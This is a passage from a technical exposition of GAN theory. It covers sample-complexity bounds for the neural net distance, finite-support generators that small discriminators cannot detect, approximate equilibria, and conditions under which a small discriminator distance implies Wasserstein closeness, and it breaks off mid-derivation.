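$$\big|d_{NN}(\hat P_{\text{real}},\hat P_G) - d_{NN}(P_{\text{real}},P_G)\big| \le \varepsilon$$

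The data dimension enters the formula only through $p$, since a fully connected network has at least one weight for every input value. The ideal distances, by contrast, require a number of samples exponential in the dimension.

The original GAN does not quite satisfy the conditions, because log t is unbounded below as t approaches 0. Arora and colleagues replace log t with φ(t) = log(δ + (1−δ)t), which stays between log δ and 0. With δ = 0.01, Δ is about 4.6, and the theorem requires about 21 times as many samples as it does for Δ = 1. The constant $L$ can grow exponentially with the number of layers, but it appears only inside the logarithm, where it adds at most a term proportional to the number of layers.

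### The proof

The difficulty is the same as with the best 1-Lipschitz function: a sample average is accurate for one discriminator fixed in advance, but training finds the best discriminator from the same samples. The proof therefore has to show that the sample averages are accurate for all discriminators at once. Specifically, it has to show that for every $v$,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{real}}}[\phi(D_v)] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P_{\text{real}}}[\phi(D_v)]\big| \le \varepsilon/2$$

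and that the same holds for φ(1−$D_v$) on the generated side.

The theorem follows from these two bounds. Let $D_v$ be the best discriminator for the populations. Replacing each population with its sample lowers the value of $D_v$ by at most ε/2, so the sample distance is at least the population distance minus ε. The same argument, starting from the best discriminator for the samples, shows that the sample distance is at most the population distance plus ε.

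The proof of the bounds uses a finite set of parameter vectors, called a net, such that every $v$ in $\mathcal{V}$ lies within $\varepsilon/(8LL_\phi)$ of one of them. A ball in $p$ dimensions needs at most $(1+16LL_\phi/\varepsilon)^p$ such points. For $p = 1{,}000$, $L = 1{,}000$, $L_\phi = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this limit has more than 5,000 digits, but only its natural logarithm, about 12,000, affects the sample size.

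For each discriminator in the net, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a sample average is off by more than ε/4:

$$\Pr\Big[\big|\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{real}}}[\phi(D_v)] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P_{\text{real}}}[\phi(D_v)]\big| > \tfrac{\varepsilon}{4}\Big] \le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{m\varepsilon^2}{32\Delta^2}\Big)$$

The chance that any of them fails, on either the real or the generated side, is at most the sum of the individual chances. That sum is below $e^{-p}$ when

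$$m \ge \frac{32\Delta^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big[p\log\!\Big(1+\frac{16LL_\phi}{\varepsilon}\Big) + p + \log 4\Big]$$

Each discriminator outside the net has a neighbour in the net whose value of φ differs by at most ε/8 at every input. Replacing the discriminator by its neighbour therefore changes the population average and the sample average by at most ε/8 each, so the discriminator's two averages differ by at most ε/4 + ε/8 + ε/8 = ε/2.

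(The printed proof has several slips that do not affect the theorem. Its first chain of inequalities starts from the population distance where it should start from the sample distance, and omits the constant. The exponent in its tail bound is 16 times too large, and the inequality after the union bound points the wrong way.)

The bound for the real data depends only on the discriminators and the training set, so it holds for every generator at once, including one that has trained on the same examples for thousands of steps. The bound for the generated data needs only fresh samples from each generator. Arora and colleagues could therefore extend the guarantee to every iteration of training. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) likewise shows that a small enough discriminator class guarantees generalisation under the neural net distance, however large the generator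 is.

### How loose the bound is

The error in Theorem 3.1 shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithms, and no method can improve on that rate. In *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance*, Ji and Liang (2018) proved that any estimator based on $m$ samples from each distribution has an error of order $1/\sqrt m$ or larger for some pair of distributions, with probability at least one quarter.

The error does not always grow with the parameter count. The linear critic has 1,000 parameters, but its error of 0.006 depends only on the length of a typical data point and the limit on the length of $w$, so it would be the same with 100,000 dimensions and 100,000 parameters. Ji and Liang proved a bound of this type for deep networks. It replaces $p$ with the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices, times a factor that depends on the depth and in some cases on the data dimension. Their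 lower bound for networks with ReLU activations (which output the larger of their input and 0) contains the same product, so the product is not an artefact of the proof. The product can still be large. For example, it is 3,125 for five layers with a norm of 5 each.

Another weakness is that the constant $L$ is usually unknown for a given network, as *Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) points out. The bounds collected in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) instead use the pseudo-dimension, which measures how flexibly a class of functions can fit arbitrary values. For ReLU networks, the parameter count and depth give an upper bound on the pseudo-dimension.

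### A finite list of images that no discriminator in the class detects

Corollary 3.2 of Arora and colleagues uses the same bounds to find a bad generator with a good score. Draw $m$ images at random from $P_{\text{real}}$, with $m$ as large as the theorem requires, and let the generator output one of these images at random each time. Its distribution is an empirical distribution $\hat P$ with a support of $m$ images. For every discriminator in the class,

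$$\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{real}}}[\phi(D_v)] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\phi(1-D_v)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{real}}}[\phi(D_v)+\phi(1-D_v)] + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \;\le\; 2\phi(\tfrac12) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

The first inequality replaces the average over the list by the average over the population and adds an error term of ε/2. The second holds because φ is concave. Subtracting $2\phi(\tfrac12)$ shows that the neural net distance between the list and the whole population is at most ε/2, half the bound in the corollary.

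The left-hand side contains $P_{\text{real}}$ rather than a sample from it, so the inequality applies to a discriminator with unlimited held-out data, and even to one whose designer knows the list of images in advance. The limit comes from the discriminator's capacity, so more data would not remove it.

This failure is different from memorising the training set. Under the ideal distances, a generator that replays its training examples is close to the training sample but far from the population, so fresh real data reveal the copying. For the generator in Corollary 3.2, the distance is small on both the samples and the population, so it meets the formal definition of generalisation. Its images can be $m$ draws from the population outside the training set, in which case a search for copies of training examples finds nothing, however large the training set is.

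More training data does not remove the problem either. It brings the sample distance closer to the population distance, but the population distance between the list of images and the real distribution is already at most ε/2. Once the training set reaches the size in the theorem, enlarging it changes any generator's score by at most about ε.

### Two discriminators in numbers

Without constants and logarithms, the formula is $p/\varepsilon^2$. At ε = 0.1, it gives 100,000 images for a discriminator with 1,000 parameters and a billion for one with 10 million. With the omitted factors included and φ(t) = t, the explicit bound from the proof is about 400 times larger than $p/\varepsilon^2$ when $L = 1{,}000$ and about 900 times larger when $L = 10^{10}$.

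A discriminator with 1,000 parameters is tiny for an image model, since even one linear unit on a 32×32 colour image needs 3,072 weights. The corollary is a real limitation for such a network, which can hardly tell a list of around 100,000 images, or 40 million with the constants included, from the full distribution.

For a discriminator with 10 million parameters, the corollary guarantees only that a list of a billion images escapes detection. A generator with a billion distinct outputs would be varied enough for most purposes, so this is a mild defect. The corollary does not establish that a list of a million images would also escape detection, and for continuous data there is reason to doubt it. A network can project every image onto one random line and place a narrow spike at the position of each listed image. This takes one parameter per pixel value and about ten per listed image, so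 10 million parameters are enough for about a million images. The network's output is then close to 1 on the listed images and 0 on nearly all other real images. This does not show that training would find such a network.

The other half of the theorem is of little use for a discriminator with 10 million parameters. The CIFAR-10 training set is 20,000 times smaller than a billion images, and CelebA, with about 200,000 images, is 5,000 times smaller. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the score on either dataset is close to the score on the population. The two scores may still be close, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

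### Applying the theorem to the wrong distance

Theorem 3.1 concerns the neural net distance, but it is easy to read it as a statement about the divergence that the GAN is supposed to minimise. A recent example comes from stochastic programming, which optimises decisions under uncertainty over a set of possible scenarios. Sun and Liu (2026), in *Diff2SP*, generate the scenarios with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into data in many small steps, and compare its sample requirements with those of a GAN. In their appendix they cite Theorem 3.1 for the claim that

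$$\big|\mathrm{JS}(P_{\text{real}},P_G) - \mathrm{JS}(\hat P_{\text{real}},P_G)\big|$$

shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples.

The perfect generator of Gaussian data is a counterexample, because its JS divergence from the true distribution is 0 but its JS divergence from the training sample is log 2 for every $N$. The proof also assumes that some generator comes close to the training sample in JS divergence. For continuous data, only a generator that puts positive probability on the training examples themselves can do so.

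Substituting the neural net distance would make the inequality true, but the next step would then fail. That step bounds the Wasserstein distance by the JS divergence, so it needs an upper bound on the JS divergence. With φ = log, the neural net distance is only a lower bound on twice the JS divergence. Sun and Liu's $N^{-1/4}$ rate for GANs and their claimed advantage over GANs therefore do not follow from Theorem 3.1. The $N^{-1/2}$ rate for their own method does not use this step.

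### A generator that wins for any target distribution

Arora and colleagues also asked why generators in practice so often leave the discriminator doing little better than guessing. They treated training as a two-player game, which the generator wins if no discriminator in the class can raise the objective noticeably above $2\phi(\tfrac12)$, its value when the discriminator guesses.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player gains by changing only their own. Some games have no equilibrium in fixed, or pure, strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, any fixed choice loses to another. If players may use mixed strategies, which choose at random among pure ones, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. For a GAN, a mixed generator strategy means picking one of several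 generator networks at random for each sample.

Theorem 4.2 shows that a moderate number of generators is enough. It assumes that for every image $x$, some setting of the generator produces outputs arbitrarily close to $x$, and that the discriminators are also Lipschitz in their input, with constant $L'$. Then there are

$$T = \frac{C\,\Delta^2 p \log(LL'L_\phi\, p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

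generators, for a constant $C$, whose equal mixture keeps every discriminator in the class within ε of $2\phi(\tfrac12)$. Together with a discriminator that always outputs ½, this mixture is an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε.

The proof begins with an infinite mixture in which each generator outputs almost exactly one image drawn from $P_{\text{real}}$. This mixture can be made as close to $P_{\text{real}}$ as desired in Wasserstein distance, so a Lipschitz discriminator gains almost nothing from the remaining difference. The proof then draws $T$ generators from an optimal mixture and repeats the net argument with generators in place of samples, which is why $T$ has the same form as $m$. If each generator outputs one real image, the finite mixture is the list of images in Corollary 3.2.

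This sampling trick predates GANs. *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, by Lipton and Young, proves that if the opponent has $c$ pure strategies, a player can come within ε of the optimum (for payoffs between 0 and 1) by choosing uniformly from a list of $\ln(c)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ strategies. Against a million opposing strategies, 691 suffice for ε = 0.1. Lipton and Young draw the list at random from an optimal mixed strategy. For each opposing strategy, the chance that the list falls more than ε short of the optimum is below $1/c$. The expected number of opposing strategies for which this happens is therefore below 1, so for some list it never happens. In a GAN, $c$ is the size of the net of discriminators, and its logarithm is roughly proportional to $p$.

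Theorem 4.3 combines the mixture of generators into one network. The network receives an extra Gaussian random number, whose range is divided into $T$ intervals of equal probability. A small subnetwork determines which interval the number falls in and switches off every generator except the corresponding one by subtracting a very large number before the final ReLU. A last layer adds up the outputs. The switch is ambiguous only near the boundaries between intervals, and the construction makes these regions so narrow that they change the objective by at most ε/2. The result is an approximate equilibrium in pure strategies. Arora and colleagues claimed this only for the Wasserstein objective in the conference version of their paper, and extended it to the original GAN objective in a revised version.

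The combined generator has about $p^2/\varepsilon^2$ parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 100 million for a discriminator with 1,000 parameters. For one with 10 million parameters it is $10^{16}$, which is far too many to train. This is more than necessary, because a component that outputs one fixed image needs only as many parameters as the image has pixel values. Storing a billion images of 3,072 values each takes about $3\times10^{12}$ parameters.

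Neither proof uses any property of $P_{\text{real}}$. Whether the target is photographs of faces or an arbitrary distribution with no structure that a network could learn, some generator still wins by choosing from a finite list. A discriminator that can only guess is therefore weak evidence that the generator has learned the distribution. Zhao notes that the distance may be small because the two distributions are close or because the discriminator class is too weak.

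### Indistinguishable does not imply undiverse

Complexity theorists had studied distributions that limited observers cannot tell apart before GANs existed. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2008), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, considered distributions over $n$-bit strings in which no string has probability above $2^{-(n-k)}$. They proved that for any such distribution and any circuit size $S$, some circuit can produce samples that no circuit of size $S$ distinguishes from samples of the original with advantage above $\varepsilon$. The sampling circuit is larger than $S$ by a factor polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and $2^k$.

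Their imitation has the same diversity guarantee as the original, since none of its strings has a probability above $2^{-(n-k)}$ either. The list of images in Corollary 3.2 also passes every test of limited size, but has a small support. A trained GAN that passes such tests can therefore have high or low diversity, and one needs to examine its outputs to find out which.

In both results, the generator is larger than the discriminators it fools. Trevisan and colleagues showed that this is unavoidable for any result that covers every high-entropy distribution, because no sampler of a fixed polynomial size can imitate all of them against distinguishers of every polynomial size. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) partly avoids this limit for randomised functions with yes-or-no outputs. Its simulators fool polynomially larger distinguishers, but the size of those distinguishers depends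 on the function. For particular target distributions, cryptography provides small generators whose output much larger discriminators cannot tell from the target, as a later section explains.

### Existence and training

Corollary 3.2 and the equilibrium theorems show that certain generators exist, but they give no reason to expect gradient descent to find either the list of images or the equilibrium. Arora and colleagues took the equilibrium results as a reason to train small mixtures of generators, but left convergence of training as an open problem.

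They also constructed a game with an equilibrium that a natural procedure never reaches. The real data are three equally likely points on a circle, at 0°, 120° and 240°. The generator outputs one of three points at random and can place them anywhere, so it can match the data exactly. The discriminator's output is the average of three narrow bumps, whose centres it can also place anywhere. If the generator puts one point at each of the three angles and the discriminator centres one bump at each, neither can improve.

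Suppose the players now take turns, each choosing the best response to the other's last move, and all three generated points start at 0°. The best discriminator puts its bumps near 120° and 240°, the real points that the generator misses. With three bumps and two places, one place gets at least two bumps, and the generator's best response is to move all three of its points there. The discriminator then moves its bumps to the two real points that the generator now misses, and the cycle continues. The discriminator reaches its inner maximum in every round, but the three generated points always coincide, within 0.1 radians of a single real point.

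## When a small neural net distance does imply closeness

By Corollary 3.2, a generator that outputs only a finite list of images can come within ε/2 of the real distribution in neural net distance. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, proved a theorem that seems to rule this out. Two different distributions on a closed and bounded region never have distance zero, even if every discriminator in the class is a single neuron.

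Both results are true because the distance between the list and the real distribution is small but not zero. A discriminator class is separating if two distributions are identical whenever the distance between them is zero. Separation alone does not determine how different two distributions at a distance of 0.01 can be.

### Why one neuron separates

If the integral probability metric $d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)$ is zero, every discriminator in the class $\mathcal F$ has the same average under $P$ and $Q$. Averages are linear, so the same is true of every function in the linear span of $\mathcal F$ and the constants. Two functions that differ by at most η everywhere have averages that differ by at most η, so the equality extends to every function that this span can approximate uniformly.

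Zhang and colleagues show in Theorem 2.2 that $\mathcal F$ is separating if its span can uniformly approximate every bounded continuous function, because the averages of all such functions determine a distribution. The condition is also necessary on a closed and bounded region.

A single-neuron discriminator computes $\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$, where σ is its activation function, and has only $d+1$ parameters. The span of these discriminators, meaning all their weighted sums, contains networks with one hidden layer of any width. Leshno and colleagues proved in 1993 that these networks can approximate every continuous function on a closed and bounded region exactly when σ is not a polynomial. The linear critic fails this condition because weighted sums of linear functions are still linear, so it detects only differences in the mean.

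ReLU neurons separate even if their weights are bounded, since multiplying $w$ and $b$ by a positive number only rescales the output. (Zhang and colleagues write that bounded weights are not enough for tanh or sigmoid neurons, but they are. Differences between neurons with nearly equal weights approximate derivatives with respect to the weights, and at $w=0$ these derivatives yield every monomial in the coordinates of $x$.)

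A direct argument also works for ReLU. For any unit vector $v$, the average of $\max(v\cdot x+b,0)$ over $x$ has slope in $b$ equal to the probability that $v\cdot x$ exceeds $-b$. The averages for all $b$ therefore determine the distribution of the projection $v\cdot x$, and the projections in all directions together determine the distribution of $x$. The argument does not need a bounded region, so it also covers Gaussian data.

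### Small is not zero

Under the same span condition, Theorem 2.5 of Zhang and colleagues shows that if $d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q_k)$ tends to zero, then $Q_k$ converges weakly to $P$. This means that the average of every bounded continuous function under $Q_k$ tends to its average under $P$. The converse holds if a single bound applies to the values and Lipschitz constants of all the discriminators. On a closed and bounded region, the Wasserstein distance tends to zero exactly when $Q_k$ converges weakly to $P$. The same sequences therefore converge under both distances, but the ratio between the distances can be arbitrarily large.

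Increasing the sample size illustrates this. Take the Gaussian $N(0,I/d)$ with $d=1{,}000$ again, and ReLU neurons with $\|v\|\le1$ and $|b|\le1$. By a standard bound, the one-neuron distance between the empirical distribution of $m$ samples and the Gaussian is at most $8/\sqrt m$ on average. With 50,000 samples this bound is 0.036, while the Wasserstein distance is at least about 1.2. With five million samples the average one-neuron distance is below 0.004, but the Wasserstein distance is still about 1.2. The ratio has grown from more than 30 to more than 300, and it keeps growing until the number of samples is exponential in $d$.

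Zhang and colleagues also bounded the stronger distance by the weaker one. Their stronger distance is the bounded Lipschitz distance, $d_{BL}$, which is like the Wasserstein distance except that the test functions must also stay between −1 and 1. To bound the gap for such a function, they approximate it by a sum of neurons whose coefficients have total size $r$. If the approximation error is $\epsilon(r)$, the gap is at most

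$$2\epsilon(r) + r\,d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)$$

and the best choice of $r$ balances the two terms. In high dimension $\epsilon(r)$ falls very slowly, so the resulting bound is weak. For ReLU neurons and data in the unit ball, it is

$$d_{BL}(P,Q) \lesssim d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)^{2/(d+3)}$$

where the symbol $\lesssim$ hides constants and, here, a logarithmic factor. For $d=20$, ignoring these, a guarantee of $d_{BL}\le0.1$ requires a one-neuron distance of about 3 × 10⁻¹².

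### The price of a stronger class

Enlarging $\mathcal F$ strengthens the distance but also makes it harder to estimate. Zhang and colleagues measured the difficulty by the Rademacher complexity. Give each of the $m$ samples a random sign $\tau_i$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the best function in the class match the signs:

$$R_m(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac2m\sum_{i=1}^m\tau_i f(x_i)\Big]$$

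Random signs have no pattern to learn, so a high complexity means the class can fit noise. If $\mathcal F$ contains all functions with values between −1 and 1, some function matches all the signs, and the complexity is 2 however large $m$ is. For bounded Lipschitz functions in $d > 2$ dimensions, the complexity falls like $m^{-1/d}$, and for one ReLU neuron it falls like $1/\sqrt m$.

The average distance between the population and its sample, measured by $\mathcal F$, is at most $R_m(\mathcal F)$. Now suppose that training returns a generated distribution $Q$ whose distance from the sample is within ε of the lowest that any generator achieves. Replacing the population by the sample costs at most $d_{\mathcal F}(P,\hat P)$ for $Q$ and the same again for the generator that is best for the population. Therefore

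$$d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)\le\inf_{P_G}d_{\mathcal F}(P,P_G)+2\,d_{\mathcal F}(P,\hat P)+\varepsilon$$

For one ReLU neuron and a perfect optimiser, the excess over the best generator is of order $1/\sqrt m$.

This fast rate is lost when the neural net distance is converted to a stronger distance. If some generator matches the data exactly, combining the fast rate with the bound on $d_{BL}$ gives an error of order $m^{-1/(d+3)}$. Training directly on the bounded Lipschitz distance gives $m^{-1/d}$, which is about the same. A small discriminator class makes the training score reliable, but the score must then be extremely small to guarantee closeness.

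### Restricting the generators as well

The conversion is so weak because it has to hold for every pair of distributions, including a population and a list of its samples. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, required it only for distributions that the generator can produce. Let $\mathcal G$ be the family of these distributions, and assume that it contains the real one. The discriminator class has restricted approximability with respect to $\mathcal G$ if, for all $P$ and $Q$ in $\mathcal G$,

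$$\gamma_L\big(W(P,Q)\big)\lesssim d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)\lesssim\gamma_U\big(W(P,Q)\big)$$

Here $\gamma_L$ and $\gamma_U$ are increasing functions that are zero at zero. In most of their results $\gamma_U(t)=t$, and $\gamma_L(t)$ is a power of $t$ between $t$ and $t^2$.

The left inequality prevents mode collapse. If the real data form clusters a distance $r$ apart and the Wasserstein distance is far below $r$, the generator must cover most of the clusters. The right inequality means that a large neural net distance reflects a real difference between the distributions. If the discriminator class also has low Rademacher complexity, a moderate number of samples is enough to estimate $d_{\mathcal F}$.

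### The Gaussian case in full

Let $\mathcal G$ contain every Gaussian $N(\mu,\Sigma)$ whose mean has length at most $D$ and whose standard deviation in every direction lies between $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$. The discriminators are the neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(v\cdot x+b)$ with $\|v\|\le1$ and $|b|\le D$. Bai and colleagues proved that for any two members $P_1$ and $P_2$ of the family,

$$\frac{\sigma_{\min}}{2\sqrt{2\pi d}\,\sigma_{\max}}\,W(P_1,P_2)\le d_{\mathcal F}(P_1,P_2)\le W(P_1,P_2)$$

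The right inequality holds because every such neuron is 1-Lipschitz. The left one takes three steps.

We first bound the distance between the means. Any number $t$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$, so a linear critic is the difference of two neurons in the class. The linear critic that points along $\mu_1-\mu_2$ has a gap of $\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|$, so at least one of its two neurons has a gap of at least half that size. Hence $d_{\mathcal F}\ge\tfrac12\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|$.

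Next, the spreads. Fix a unit vector $v$, and let $s_1\ge s_2$ be the standard deviations of $v\cdot x$ under the two Gaussians, numbered so that the first is the larger. The average of ReLU over a Gaussian variable with mean $a$ and standard deviation $s$ is $s\,R(a/s)$, where $R(u)$ is the average of $\max(Z+u,0)$ for a standard Gaussian $Z$. The function $R$ is increasing, and $R(0)=1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.40$. Choose the sign of $v$ so that $v\cdot\mu_1\ge v\cdot\mu_2$, and set $b=-v\cdot(\mu_1+\mu_2)/2$, which puts the neuron's threshold midway between the projected means. The input to the ReLU then has a mean of at least 0 under $P_1$ and at most 0 under $P_2$, so

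$$\mathbb E_{P_1}[\mathrm{ReLU}(v\cdot x+b)]-\mathbb E_{P_2}[\mathrm{ReLU}(v\cdot x+b)]\ge\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

(The printed proof has $\mu_1-\mu_2$ in the formula for $b$, where it needs the sum.)

The difference $s_1-s_2$ equals $v^\top(\Sigma_1-\Sigma_2)v/(s_1+s_2)$, and the denominator is at most $2\sigma_{\max}$. With $v$ in the direction where the variances differ most, the numerator is the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_1-\Sigma_2$ in absolute value. A standard matrix inequality says that this eigenvalue is at least $2\sigma_{\min}$ times the corresponding one for $\Sigma_1^{1/2}-\Sigma_2^{1/2}$. That in turn is at least $1/\sqrt d$ times the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Together,

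$$d_{\mathcal F}\ge\frac{\sigma_{\min}}{\sqrt{2\pi d}\,\sigma_{\max}}\,\big\|\Sigma_1^{1/2}-\Sigma_2^{1/2}\big\|_F$$

Finally, we bound the Wasserstein distance from above by using one standard Gaussian vector $z$ for both distributions, with $x=\mu_1+\Sigma_1^{1/2}z$ and $y=\mu_2+\Sigma_2^{1/2}z$. This transport plan has mean squared distance $\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\|\Sigma_1^{1/2}-\Sigma_2^{1/2}\|_F^2$, so the Wasserstein distance is at most the square root of this sum, which is at most the sum of the two norms. Since $d_{\mathcal F}$ is at least as large as each of the two lower bounds, it is at least their average, and the left inequality follows.

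The loss of a factor of order $1/\sqrt d$ does occur. For example, when $d=1{,}000$, draws from $N(0,I/d)$ and $N(0,4I/d)$ have typical lengths of 1 and 2, and the Wasserstein distance between the distributions is about 1. A single neuron depends on only one projection, where the standard deviations are 0.032 and 0.063, so its mean output can differ between the two distributions by at most 0.013. The theorem guarantees a gap of at least 0.003. With $D=1$, the constants in the proof bound the average sampling error by $32/\sqrt m$, so about 26 million samples are enough to bring it below half of the 0.013 gap. This number is large but grows in proportion to $d$, whereas estimating the Wasserstein distance itself takes a number of samples exponential in $d$.

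The same neurons cannot distinguish the Gaussian from the empirical distribution of a large sample drawn from it. A Gaussian generator cannot produce that empirical distribution, so this does not contradict the theorem. In a family with $\sigma_{\max}=2\sigma_{\min}$, the Wasserstein distance is at most about 320 times the one-neuron distance.

Bai and colleagues treated mixtures of $k$ Gaussians in a similar way, with discriminators that compute differences of log densities. Mixtures bear more directly on mode collapse, because they have distinct modes that a generator could miss. For components with identity covariance and means of length at most $D$, the neural net distance is at least a constant times $W^2/(D^2+1)$.

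### Invertible and injective generators

For neural network generators the method rests on an identity that both papers use. The sum of the two KL divergences between densities $p$ and $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)=\mathbb E_p\Big[\log\frac pq\Big]-\mathbb E_q\Big[\log\frac pq\Big]$$

The right-hand side is the difference between the average of the log density ratio under one distribution and its average under the other. If the discriminator class contains the log density ratio, the neural net distance is at least the sum of the divergences.

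Bai and colleagues built such a class for invertible generators. The noise vector has as many coordinates as the data, every weight matrix is square and invertible, and the activation function is invertible. The log density of an output $x$ is then the log density of the noise $G^{-1}(x)$ plus a log determinant that accounts for stretching. The inverse $G^{-1}$ is itself a network with the same number of layers, and the log determinant is a constant from the weight matrices plus a sum of terms from the activations. A network with one extra layer can therefore compute $\log p$, and subtracting two such networks gives the log density ratio.

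If distributions are made by applying smooth maps to Gaussian noise, their squared Wasserstein distance is at most a constant times the KL divergences. Combining this with Theorem 4.2 gives $W^2\lesssim d_{\mathcal F}$. If the training score is $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ and the sampling error is $\varepsilon_{\text{gen}}$, the Wasserstein distance is at most of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{train}}+\varepsilon_{\text{gen}}}$.

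The sampling error is of order $\sqrt{d^4\log m/(\delta^4m)}$, where δ is the smallest standard deviation of any noise coordinate and is at most 1. This is polynomial in the dimension $d$, but for a 32×32 colour image $d$ is 3,072 and $d^4$ is about 9 × 10¹³, so the bound is informative only for datasets of well over a hundred trillion images.

Invertible generators also spread their outputs over the whole space, while photographs probably lie near a surface of much lower dimension. Bai and colleagues cite experiments in which GAN training made the KL divergence on real images very large, and infer that an invertible network cannot generate real images. They therefore extended the method to injective generators, which map a short noise vector to a longer output without ever mapping two inputs to the same point. The KL divergence between two such distributions is usually infinite, so they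 blur both with Gaussian noise of size β and add a penalty for the blurring:

$$\tilde d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)=\inf_{\beta\ge0}\big(d_{\mathcal F}(P^\beta,Q^\beta)+\beta\log(1/\beta)\big)^{1/2}$$

The Wasserstein distance $W$ is at most a constant times $\tilde d_{\mathcal F}$. The reverse bound is much weaker, since $\tilde d_{\mathcal F}$ is at most a polynomial in $d$ times $W^{1/6}$, plus an exponentially small term.

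The generators have to be restricted in some way, because unrestricted networks can probably produce outputs that no efficient discriminator can distinguish from the real data.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether ordinary discriminators behave like the ones they designed. They trained Wasserstein GANs on points from a circle and from a spiral in the plane. The generator and discriminator each had two hidden layers of 50 units, and the discriminator took ten steps per generator step. During training they measured the neural net distance with a freshly trained discriminator and the Wasserstein distance with an exact solver. Both distances were large after 500 iterations, when the generator was still poor, and both fell as it improved. But in two dimensions a small network can approximate most Lipschitz functions well, so this result is weak evidence that the two distances would agree for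 images.

From these experiments they conjectured that GANs lose variety because training fails to minimise the neural net distance, not because there are too few samples. In support, they note that a well-trained discriminator can often tell a GAN's outputs from real data.

### Four sources of error

Separately, researchers have studied how fast the generated distribution approaches the real one as the training set grows. *Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* split the error into three parts, for the generator, the discriminator and the samples. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2021) refined this split in *An Error Analysis of Generative Adversarial Networks for Learning Distributions*, and their version is now standard.

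Training uses the discriminator class $\mathcal F$, but a possibly different class $\mathcal H$ judges the result. For the Wasserstein distance on a bounded region, $\mathcal H$ is the set of 1-Lipschitz functions. Let $\mathcal E$ be the largest error with which $\mathcal F$ approximates a member of $\mathcal H$, and let $Q$ be the trained generator's distribution. Three inequalities give the split:

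$$d_{\mathcal H}(P,Q)\le d_{\mathcal H}(P,\hat P)+d_{\mathcal H}(\hat P,Q)$$

$$d_{\mathcal H}(\hat P,Q)\le d_{\mathcal F}(\hat P,Q)+2\mathcal E$$

$$d_{\mathcal F}(\hat P,Q)\le\inf_{P_G}d_{\mathcal F}(\hat P,P_G)+\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$$

The first is the triangle inequality. The second holds because replacing a test function by the nearest discriminator changes each of its two averages by at most $\mathcal E$. The third defines the optimisation error $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, the gap between the score training reaches and the best score. Together they bound the total error by the sum of the generator's approximation error, twice the discriminator's approximation error, the sampling error of the real data and $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$. If training uses a finite set of noise vectors, the bound also includes a second sampling error, counted twice.

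For data in the unit cube with $d>2$, Huang and colleagues chose the network sizes so that the Wasserstein error is of order $m^{-1/d}$, apart from $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$. The training set itself approaches the population at the same rate. The rates match because the generator in their theorem has on the order of $m$ parameters, enough to reproduce any $m$ points to any accuracy, so its approximation error vanishes. A generator that only output the training points would satisfy the same guarantee.

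Their theorem also covers data near a set of lower dimension $d^*$, where the rate improves to $m^{-1/d^*}$ up to a logarithm and a term for the noise around the set. But the discriminator's width times its depth in their construction is of order $m^{d/(2d^*)}$, which still depends on the number of pixel values, $d$. With $m=50{,}000$, $d=3{,}072$ and $d^*=20$, this product is about 10³⁶¹.

*Statistical Error Bounds for GANs with Nonlinear Objective Functionals* (2024) extends the split to objectives that are not simple differences between averages, including restricted versions of the f-divergences. The nonlinearity changes only the error from sampling the noise vectors.

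### Smooth data and optimal rates

To do better than the training set, the generator has to fill in the space between the examples correctly, and this requires an assumption about the data. The usual one is smoothness. Stéphanovitch, Aamari and Levrard (2023), in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks Are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, assumed that the real data come from applying an unknown map to uniform noise in $d$ dimensions, and that the map has $s+1$ bounded derivatives. The data may have many more coordinates than $d$. For suitable generator and critic networks, they proved that the expected Wasserstein error is, up to logarithms and for $d>2$, of order

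$$m^{-(s+1)/(2s+d)}$$

This rate is minimax optimal, meaning no estimator has a faster worst-case rate over the distributions that satisfy the assumptions. For $d=20$, halving the error takes 2,048 times as much data with $s=1$, 32 times with $s=5$ and about 12 times with $s=10$, compared with about a million times for the raw training set. An earlier GAN analysis by Chae, under a similar assumption, gave the rate $m^{-s/(2s+d)}$, which requires about four million times as much data to halve the error with $d=20$ and $s=1$.

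The proof contains a result of the kind that restricted approximability requires. Let $d_{s+1}$ be the distance that uses only very smooth test functions, with $s+1$ bounded derivatives. This distance is weaker than the Wasserstein distance. But for two distributions that satisfy the assumptions, Stéphanovitch and colleagues proved that, up to logarithmic factors,

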